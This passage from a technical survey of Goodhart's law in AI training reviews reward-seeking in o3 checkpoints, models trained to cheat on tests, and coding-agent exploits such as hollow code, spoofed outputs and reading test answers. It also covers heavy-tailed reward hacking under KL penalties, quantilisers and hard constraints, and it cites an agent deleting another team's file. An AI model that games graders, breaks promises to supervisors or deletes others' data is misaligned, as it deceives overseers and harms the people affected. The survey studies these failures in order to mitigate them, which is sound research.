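They applied this method to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

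| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Højmark and colleagues checked whether results like this could arise simply because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. They compared graders with other authorities, using preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow during training. Better absorption should also have strengthened the effect when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, but that effect changed comparatively little.

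The trend varied between evaluations, though. In the promise test, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer at the early checkpoint, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint already broke most of its promises, and its rate of 87 per cent after learning that the grader rewarded completion was close to the original, so this knowledge did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly stopped breaking promises.

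Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, so learning to cheat on tests also made the model follow graders' preferences more generally.

These results may supply what was missing for adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose own aim is the metric. The models may instead have learned to treat the grader as the authority on what a task requires, which usually worked in training, and kept doing so when the documents said otherwise. That would be closer to extremal Goodhart, because a relation that usually held in training fails in an unfamiliar situation. The experiments cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour and leave open whether the models seek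 approval as an end in itself.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, for a fixed amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why this might happen, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If these are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 environments, it has 10 chances. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts.

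A habit of doing the task properly earns the same reward as a habit of reward-seeking wherever the grader is sound, so reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader is flawed. More variety in the training environments may therefore remove narrow tricks without favouring reward-seeking over honest work. If 5 per cent of the environments have exploitable graders, only 500 of 10,000 attempts favour reward-seeking, so fixing those graders should matter more than reducing the variety.

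### Sorting coding failures by variant

Belenky and colleagues also try to sort coding agents' failures into the four variants of Goodhart's law. They assign four of Terminal-Wrench's 11 exploit categories to variants, but don't label individual runs. Each of those four categories also fits at least one other variant.

| Exploit | Their label | Another label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: code that passes the checks without doing the work | Extremal | Causal, because it changes the test result without making the program correct |
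| Output spoofing: faked results | Extremal | Causal, for the same reason |
| Structural extraction: reading the test's source to find the expected outputs | Adversarial | Causal, because the answers raise only the score |
| Constraint loophole: following the letter of the specification but not its intent | Causal | Extremal, if the specification left out something that usually came with it |

Their examples overlap too. They call it extremal when an agent required to maximise test coverage writes trivial tests that always pass, and causal when an agent required to add unit tests writes tests that pass without showing that the code is correct.

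None of the four exploits is regressional. Their definition of regressional Goodhart, a correlation that weakens under pressure, differs from the usual one and sounds more like extremal Goodhart. For example, a request for fast code produces code that is fast but impossible to maintain.

Regressional failures in the usual sense probably occur in coding. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's attempts are correct and pass the tests, and another 1 per cent are wrong but pass by chance. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, half of its submissions will be wrong, even though it never cheated. Someone who looked only for exploits would miss these errors.

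The motive is no easier to classify. Terminal-Wrench obtained its cheats by telling the agents in their prompts to cheat. If "adversarial" means that the agent set out to beat the test, the label could apply to every cheat in the collection.

A program that simply returns the expected outputs also shows that the overlap isn't just careless labelling. The failure looks causal, because tests may be a good guide for choosing among honest attempts and fail only once someone writes code to satisfy them. But a random search through enough programs would eventually find the same program, so the failure is also extremal. Both descriptions are correct, and new tests with different expected outputs would catch the program in either case.

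The labels matter more when they imply different remedies. Training on better tests might break an agent's habit of writing hollow code. But if the agent writes hollow code because it expects the grader to miss it, better tests might only teach it to look for another gap in the tests. The two kinds of agent could leave identical records, so labelling finished runs would not tell them apart. An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' might distinguish them by changing what the agent believes about the grader and checking whether the hollow code disappears.

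## Limiting how hard a metric is optimised

A developer with a flawed reward model can try to improve it or rely on it less. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act in, gives a reason to think that relying on it less would help. It suggests that the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation power increases. If so, moderate pressure might capture much of a metric's benefit and avoid the worst failures. The order is only rough, since an agent that can read a test's answers needs very little pressure to cheat.

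### Quantilisation

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. The designer chooses a trusted base distribution π₀, such as the actions a human would probably take. A q-quantiliser ranks outputs by the metric M, keeps the top fraction q of π₀, and samples from that fraction in proportion to π₀. It imitates π₀ when q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

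Every output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output gets probability zero. So for each output x

π(x) ≤ π₀(x)/q

Now let H(x) be the harm that output x does, which can be anything as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by H(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

E[H under π] ≤ (1/q) · E[H under π₀]

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times (MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, 2015). The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which outputs are harmful or how the metric goes wrong.

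Taylor also showed that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If a strategy made any output more than 1/q times as likely, the bound would fail in the case where only that output does harm. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore respect the same cap. A quantiliser scores highest under that cap because it gives the top-ranked outputs as much probability as the cap allows, working down the ranking until no probability is left.

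The earlier example of a chatbot whose reward model gives its highest score to a rare poor answer shows how this works.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the poor answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

This is the worst case for the bound, because the harmful answer has the top score, so its probability rises by the full factor of 1/q. A designer who knows that the base gives poor answers 2 per cent of the time, and can accept 4 per cent, can safely set q to 0.5. At q = 0.02 the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything.

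### When the guarantee fails

The bound applies to one decision at a time. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base. The factor of 10 still holds for the total harm if the harms of the separate actions add up, but it can fail if harm comes from the combination, as when a trading system places a series of ordinary orders that together crash a market. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

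MIRI describes a second problem, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose ordinary actions do 100 units of harm and 101 units of good on average. A 0.1-quantiliser might do 1,000 units of harm, with no guarantee that the good would also increase.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the discrepancy ξ itself as the harm. If the metric never understates the goal, ξ is never negative, and the same argument gives

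E[G under π] ≥ E[M under π] − (1/q) · E[ξ under π₀]

If the metric sometimes understates the goal, its understatements and overstatements can cancel out under the base distribution, and the quantiliser may then select only the overstatements. Carey shows that the guarantee weakens as the largest possible understatement grows, and disappears if the understatement has no limit.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated environments, using human demonstrations as the base. In each environment, an agent trained to maximise the metric gamed it. The pinball agent, for example, trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilisers earned more true reward than these agents, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop. Quantilisers did somewhat worse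 than imitation in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applies.

A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The quantilisers learned by imitating only the top-scoring demonstrations, and the top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball games is about four games.

### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models usually limit the pressure in another way, by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises

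E[M] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it started. The reward model learned from outputs like those of the starting policy, so its errors should be smaller nearby.

The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(M/λ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Since M = G + ξ,

exp(M/λ) = exp(G/λ) · exp(ξ/λ)

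If the error is independent of the goal, these two factors act separately, and the goal rises exactly as it would if the metric were perfect. The error only inflates the score and uses up some KL divergence. In the normal model with ε = 1, the goal rises by 1/λ and the score by 2/λ.

The rescaling works only if exp(ξ/λ) has a finite average. When the error's tail is thinner than exponential, the average is finite for every λ. When the tail is heavy, the average is infinite for every λ, and no policy is best because the score minus the penalty can rise without limit.

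Kwa and colleagues proved that, when a score is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the score's error exceeds a large value t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new policy produces such outputs once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above a million average 1.5 million, so the average score rises by about 1,500. The KL divergence is only about 0.03 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from picking the better of two answers. But the policy is hardly more useful than the base model, because 999 in 1,000 outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

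The same trick fails with normally distributed errors. If one output in 100 had an error above 100 standard deviations, the average score would rise by only about one standard deviation, and the change would require a KL divergence of about 50 nats.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some do by adjusting λ during training. The policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, while keeping its other answers good adds little to the score. They produced this failure in a small language model by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual, then text that consisted largely of "the", with scores above a billion.

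### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with each model, and scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one, Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail declines.

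The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the goal and the error would not usually cancel out.

A sample of 16,000 outputs gives little information about those rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1 per cent of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. For the same KL divergence, a developer could instead pick the best of about 1.7 million answers. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better exploit could exist.

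The KL penalty would be sufficient if the error were light-tailed and independent of the goal, but the error probably isn't independent. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because the error depended on the goal. The scores may also have fallen because OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

It is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and to average zero at every goal value. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the goal has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the goal value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling options, so no amount of selection can push the average goal value above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because options near 1 need slightly less error to pass.)

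### Stricter penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also observe that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study them. They raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the goal.

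With a KL penalty, the small model's score generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on Rényi divergence, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

log Σ π(x)² / π₀(x)

and higher orders weigh large increases in probability even more heavily. In the example with errors above a million, the order-2 divergence is about 28 nats, where the KL divergence was 0.03. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio π(x)/π₀(x), which is exactly what a quantiliser caps at log(1/q). So the quantiliser and the KL penalty lie at opposite ends of one family of limits.

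The experiment probably overstates the advantage of changing the divergence. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the score can rise, but this does not show that the goal improves.

Raising scores to a power also leaves their order unchanged, so best of n and quantilisation would pick the same answers. Only methods that respond to the size of a score are vulnerable to this kind of heavy tail. Developers can also clip extreme scores, but this causes problems when the extremes are real. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore huge gains and losses.

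Tails can also become heavier under attack. Zhang and colleagues' method, TOMPA, searches directly for token patterns and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards. Light tails on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence about what a policy might find if it trains against the reward model for long enough.

### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why performance on the true goal can rise and then fall as a metric is optimised, even without noise or heavy tails. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's total reward depends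 on how far its point lies in that direction.

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the metric fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that improves the goal fastest, the goal improves too, until the policy reaches a constraint. The policy then moves along the constraint in whichever direction still raises the metric, which may take it away from the goal.

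For a two-dimensional example, let the metric be M = y and the goal be G = x + y, so that their directions are 45 degrees apart. The possible policies are those with x and y at least zero and y no more than 5 − x/2. Training starts at x = 4, y = 0 and moves straight up to the sloping edge at y = 3, which raises the goal from 4 to 7. It then moves along the edge to x = 0, y = 5, which raises the metric from 3 to 5 but lowers the goal from 7 to 5.

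Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the metric and the goal. Training should stop when the metric's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the metric's direction. At that point the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the metric, so continuing would lower at least one goal within θ of the metric. In the example, the gain drops from 1 to 0.45 at the wall, which is below the threshold of sin 45° = 0.71, so training stops with the goal at its peak of 7.

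But if the goal had been y − x, which is also 45 degrees from the metric, sliding along the wall would have raised it from −1 to 5, and the rule would have forgone that entire gain. The rule protects against the worst goal the angle allows, so it often stops optimisation too soon for the actual goal.

They tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and the pairs of rewards, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

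That precaution gives up a lot, since about four runs in five would have had no fall anyway. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

### Satisficing and aspirations

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a satisficing agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. If a faulty sensor inflates a robot's rewards in the shower, a robot that maximises observed reward will stay there. An agent that picks at random from 1,000 states above the threshold, of which 10 have faulty rewards, has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding those 10. This approach requires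 most states above the threshold to have accurate rewards, which becomes less likely as the threshold rises.

A high threshold brings back the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem about keeping only scores above a threshold could apply to a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions.

A common objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to get a good enough score. MIRI replies that a quantiliser can avoid this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximiser. Plain satisficing has no base distribution, so it lacks this protection.

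Aspiration-based designs go further and give the agent a target score or range that it should neither fall short of nor exceed. Take the earlier example where the goal is s − s²/20 and the metric is 0.9s + 0.03, and let s go up to 30. A maximiser chooses s = 30, where the goal is −15. A satisficer that accepts any score of at least 5, and chooses evenly among the acceptable values of s, gets an average goal value of −0.5. An agent that aims for a score of exactly 5 gets a goal value of 4. A target of 27 would bring back the maximiser's result, so the designer has to know which targets are reasonable.

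### What these methods need and what they cost

All these methods assume something the designer may not have. A quantiliser needs a trusted base, the KL penalty needs well-behaved error, and the stopping rule needs a limit on the angle. If the base is a language model that cheats in a third of its runs, as agents did in one of Vaid's experiments, a quantiliser with q below 1/3 gives no guarantee against cheating.

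Maximisation assumes even more than quantilisation, because it is safe only if higher scores still mean better outcomes at the top of the metric's range. For a quantiliser, the designer only needs to estimate the base's average harm, which ordinary testing can do unless the harm is very rare. If the base cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would cheat in at most 8 per cent.

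A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem, but producing single answers requires no training. A developer can draw 100 answers from the base and return one of the top ten at random. Each harmful answer in the sample has at most a one in ten chance of being selected, so the tenfold bound holds exactly. This method becomes impractical when useful answers are so rare that the developer would have to draw millions.

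The loss of performance is a harder objection to answer. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared ways of choosing among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best of n, which picks the highest-scoring answer, typically optimised the score too hard, and accuracy fell as the score kept rising. A method that gave less weight to the highest scores avoided this decline but stopped improving early.

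Hsu and colleagues also measured how closely answers bunched near the maximum score for each of 500 prompts, and found that this varied widely between prompts. Their own method adjusts its caution to each prompt, and it was more accurate than the method that applies the same caution everywhere. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from using one level of caution for every prompt, and designers can recover some of it. However, their method estimates the bunching from the sampled scores, and this estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers.

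Quantilisers also have a drawback that better tuning cannot remove. Suppose the best plan is one that the base would produce once in a million attempts. To choose it even half the time, a quantiliser needs q to be two in a million or less, and the guarantee then allows at least 500,000 times the base's expected harm. The cap applies to good and bad outputs alike, because the method uses no information about which unusual outputs are dangerous. A designer who has that information can rule those outputs out, which restricts the options instead of the optimisation pressure.

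## What an invariant boundary is and what it can guarantee

In the earlier chatbot example, the best of 100 answers had an average quality of only 0.47, because the reward model gave its highest score to a rare poor answer. If the designer can recognise such answers and remove them before scoring, the best of 100 is almost always the good answer, with a quality of 0.9. This works without fixing the reward model or weakening the selection, because the reward model never scores the poor answers it would overrate.

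An invariant boundary is a condition that must hold whatever score the system achieves. The designer fixes it before optimisation starts and doesn't relax it to get a higher score.

### How a boundary differs from goals, metrics, penalties and alarms

One of the agents that Gray Swan tested deleted another team's 9,100-megabyte file while freeing space in a shared cache. Its developer might have had all of the following in mind:

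| | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every team has the storage it needs | Describes what the developer wants but is hard to measure |
| Metric | Megabytes freed | More is always better |
| Penalty term | Minus 5,000 points for deleting another team's file | The agent deletes the file if it gains more than 5,000 points |
| Alarm threshold | Alert an engineer after 5,000 megabytes of deletions | The agent may already have deleted the wrong file |
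| Invariant boundary | Never delete another team's file | The agent keeps the file, however large it is |

A boundary also restricts what the system itself does, without requiring it to prevent the same harm elsewhere. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic writes for its Claude models includes rules of this kind, called hard constraints. They forbid Claude to help with a bioweapons attack but don't require it to stop such attacks by any means available. Anthropic accepts the unattractive consequence that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even if doing so would prevent someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous attack.

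Hard constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. The same is not true of goals, because pursuing one can make another impossible. But refusal has drawbacks, and Anthropic warns against refusing too often. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic said that bright lines make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

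### How a large reward buys its way past a penalty

Suppose the agent earns one point per megabyte freed and loses a fixed number of points for deleting another team's file. The table shows its net gain from deleting files of different sizes.

| Size of the file (megabytes) | Net gain, penalty of 5,000 | Net gain, penalty of 10,000 | With a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | −1,000: keeps it | −6,000: keeps it | Keeps it |
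| 9,100 | +4,100: deletes it | −900: keeps it | Keeps it |
| 20,000 | +15,000: deletes it | +10,000: deletes it | Keeps it |

The developer could set the penalty above anything the agent can earn. If the whole cache holds 50,000 megabytes, a penalty of 50,001 points is enough, provided the ownership of each file is certain. If the agent estimates a one in ten chance that the 9,100-megabyte file belongs to another team, the expected penalty is only about 5,000 points, and the agent deletes the file. A penalty of a million points would prevent that, but the agent would then keep the file even if it estimated the chance at 1 per cent. The size of the penalty determines how much risk of deleting another team's file the agent accepts to free a given amount of space.

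A constraint doesn't remove this uncertainty. A rule against any risk to another team's files would probably stop the agent from deleting anything, so the developer has to say how sure the agent must be. Anthropic reserves its hard constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude knows an action falls into a forbidden category or thinks it quite likely does. In less clear cases, Claude is supposed to use its judgement.

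### Removing options before the search

The simplest way to enforce a boundary is to choose the highest-scoring policy from an allowed set. This gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero, whereas a quantiliser limits how much more likely any output can become.

*Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, a post with guidelines for using optimisation safely, gives the example of a thermostat. Its designer can leave out the option of warming the house by starting a fire, so the thermostat never has to evaluate and reject it. The post recommends listing options known to be safe rather than options known to be unsafe. A list of safe options also excludes dangerous options that nobody has thought of, which a list of unsafe options would let through.

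The designer can start with a very short list and extend it carefully. The post still advises checking the results by hand, because the safety criteria may be incomplete.

This works well when the designer can say which options are safe. It is harder to apply when training a large neural network, because nobody can look at billions of parameters and tell which settings will produce acceptable behaviour.

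### Adjusting the penalty until the constraint holds

When developers can't list the safe options, they can still measure how much harm a model does and set a limit on that harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should treat such a limit as a constraint instead of adding harm to the training objective with a fixed weight.

Let f be the loss that training tries to reduce, g the amount of harm and L the limit. A fixed penalty means minimising f + c·g for some number c that the developer picks in advance. The Lagrangian method instead minimises f + λ(g − L) and updates the weight λ during training:

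λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − L))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when it is safely below, so the developer sets the limit and training finds the weight.

In some problems, no fixed penalty weight works. Ramirez and colleagues describe one where x can be anything from 0 to π/2, the loss is cos x and the harm is sin x. If harm is limited to 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. When the weight c is less than 1, minimising the penalised loss gives x = π/2, where the harm is 1, twice the limit. When c is greater than 1, it gives x = 0, where the harm is 0 but the loss is 1. The Lagrangian method finds the right answer, although its simplest version needs damped updates to converge on this problem.

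Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and each either fell short of the target or overshot it by at least 5 percentage points. The Lagrangian method, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, hit the target 15 times. It reached 84 per cent accuracy when it did, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that worked, so the experiment mainly shows that fixed penalties are harder to tune.

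A stated limit also makes the developer easier to hold to account. Anyone can check whether a model meets it, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but can look like routine tuning.

An adjustable penalty is still a weaker boundary than an allowed set. Its weight rises only after the model has exceeded the limit, so the model violates the limit during training. That may be acceptable in a simulation but not when the system acts on real files. A limit on average harm also permits some severe cases if the others are mild enough, and a model that meets the limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that models trained with fixed penalties may also exceed the limit on new data.

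### Ranking aims in strict order

The third version is a lexicographic order, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The designer compares options on the most important aim and considers the next aim only if they tie.

Exact ties are rare, though. Suppose the first aim is to minimise the chance of losing another team's data and the second is to free space. One plan has a 0.100 per cent chance of losing data and frees 10,000 megabytes, while another has a 0.099 per cent chance and frees nothing. The second plan ranks higher under this order. An agent that followed the order would put nearly all its effort into tiny reductions in risk.

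The designer can create ties by treating every risk below 0.1 per cent as equally acceptable. If at least one plan meets this standard, the order selects the same plan as a hard constraint would. The two differ only when no plan meets it, because a hard constraint then permits no plan, which is a problem if doing nothing is also dangerous.

In that case, the plan a lexicographic order selects depends on how the designer scores failure. If the score is pass or fail, all the failing plans tie, and the agent picks the one that frees the most space, however dangerous it is. It is better to score each plan by how far its risk exceeds 0.1 per cent. Acceptable plans then still tie at zero, and if there are none, the agent picks the least risky plan.

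### What the unhackability theorem rules out

Boundaries matter partly because few metrics are safe to optimise without them, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a metric and a goal hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the metric but lower on the goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the metric and goal are unhackable, and a higher score never means a worse result.

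In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The goal scores 1 for each clean room, but the metric counts only the attic and the bedroom. The goal and metric are an unhackable pair if the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, because omitting the kitchen from the metric creates ties but never reverses a ranking.

Now let the robot toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic.

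| Policy | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the attic, and only if the coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin-tossing robot beats the kitchen-cleaning robot on the metric but does worse on the goal, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every stochastic policy (one that may choose its actions at random) is available, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score. This is because each reward function is a direction, as in the previous section's geometric picture, and unless two directions are the same, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other.

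The argument applies to any set that contains a policy together with all small variations on it, such as the set of all nearly optimal policies or the set of all nearly deterministic ones. Restricting a system to policies that score well therefore doesn't make its metric unhackable.

If the set of policies is finite, every goal has at least one unhackable metric that is neither equivalent to the goal nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line.

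But the theorem doesn't show which metric is unhackable, and a natural choice can fail. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the metric counts clean rooms. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3.

A well-chosen boundary can do better than a finite set. If the designer requires the robot to always clean the kitchen, the original metric and goal differ by exactly 1 for every remaining policy, so they rank them the same way, with or without coins. If the rule requires only a 50 per cent chance of cleaning the kitchen, the metric and goal can again rank policies in opposite orders. The rule still limits the damage, because the kitchen always contributes at least 0.5 to the goal.

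*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive", since it rules out nearly every useful metric. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. A metric may rank two policies in the wrong order without training ever moving from the better one to the worse one, and the definition treats a tiny reversal the same as a catastrophic one. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible path of optimisation, but gives little information about how often optimisation goes wrong. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, control the optimisation, or avoid relying on optimising a reward.

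### An audit that ignores rewording

Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat safety scores as evidence that online platforms comply with the law. A platform can improve its score by recommending fewer harmful posts, or by recommending the same posts with captions, thumbnails or wording that the scoring software rates as less harmful. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose a way to make the second method useless.

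The auditor first publishes which variants of a post count as equivalent. To do this, the auditor chooses the kinds of change to consider, lists what must stay the same (such as the group a post attacks), and sets how confident reviewers must be that two variants have the same meaning. Equivalent variants form a class. One class in the paper contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs.

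Burnat and Davidson then require manipulation invariance, which means that the platform's score must not change when the platform swaps one variant for another in the same class. To achieve this, they give every variant the highest score that any member of its class receives. This is the smallest change that gives equivalent variants the same score without lowering any variant's score, because the shared score must be at least as high as the highest original score in the class.

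The main worked example has four harmless items, which score between 0.05 and 0.14, and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an original version that scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and a disguised version that scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The platform passes the audit if its recommendations score at most 0.20 on average.

After the repair, both versions of every harmful item score at least 0.85. If a share H of the recommendations is harmful, the average score is at least 0.85H, so for any platform that passes

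H ≤ 0.20/0.85 = 0.235

With the direct scores, a harmful item can score as little as 0.10. The same calculation gives a limit of 2.0, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1.

The table also shows what happens when a platform shows whatever brings it the most benefit while still passing the audit.

| Scoring method | Lowest score of a harmful item | Guaranteed limit on harmful share | Harmful share the platform chooses |
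|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| Average of the class | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 |
| Maximum of the class | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 |

With direct scores, the platform shows only harmful content and still passes. With the maximum, its harmful content stays well below the guaranteed limit because the harmless items it shows also use up part of the budget.

All these scores are invented. Burnat and Davidson repeated the test with 500 random catalogues, and the repair reduced the average harmful share from 1.00 to 0.116. But they generated these catalogues to satisfy the guarantee's assumptions, so the results don't show how often the guarantee would be useful on a real platform.

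One assumption is that all variants in a class are equally harmful and that the auditor has labelled them correctly. If labels can be wrong, the auditor has to add the largest possible error rate to the limit. If the lowest harmful score is 0.90 and the error rate for each variant can be as high as 18 per cent, the limit rises from 0.222 to 0.402. Adding the average error rate isn't enough, because the platform could show only the variants the auditor mislabelled.

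The scoring software must also recognise at least one variant in every harmful class. If the highest score in some harmful class is 0.05, the limit becomes 4. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to exclude such a class from the guarantee and report it separately.

Stricter equivalence classes don't necessarily help. In a smaller example, a stricter standard of equivalence put the two versions of one harmful item in separate classes. The disguised version then kept its low score of 0.10, and the limit went back up to 2.0. Looser classes risk grouping a harmful post with a harmless one, because a chain of small changes can connect the two.

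The guarantee covers only swaps within the published classes. It doesn't apply if the platform invents new kinds of variant, lobbies the auditor to change the classes, or attacks the scoring software. It also doesn't cover sampling errors in the audit or harm that moves to other platforms.

### Boundaries need measuring too

Someone has to check whether a boundary holds, and that check is a proxy like any other. An agent forbidden to delete another team's file could change the recorded owner first, or empty the file without deleting it. English ambulance trusts had an eight-minute limit on response times, and some changed the recorded times to fall just inside it.

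Even a good check can fail under enough optimisation pressure. Suppose one option in ten is harmful and every harmful option outscores every harmless one. Suppose also that a check catches 99 per cent of the harmful options and passes all the harmless ones.

| Options that reach the final choice | Chance that the winner is harmful, no check | Chance that the winner is harmful, with the check |
|---|---|---|
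| 10 | 65% | 1.1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 67% |

The check allows about a hundred times more selection for the same risk, but the amount of selection still affects the risk, so the designer may also need to limit the optimisation pressure.

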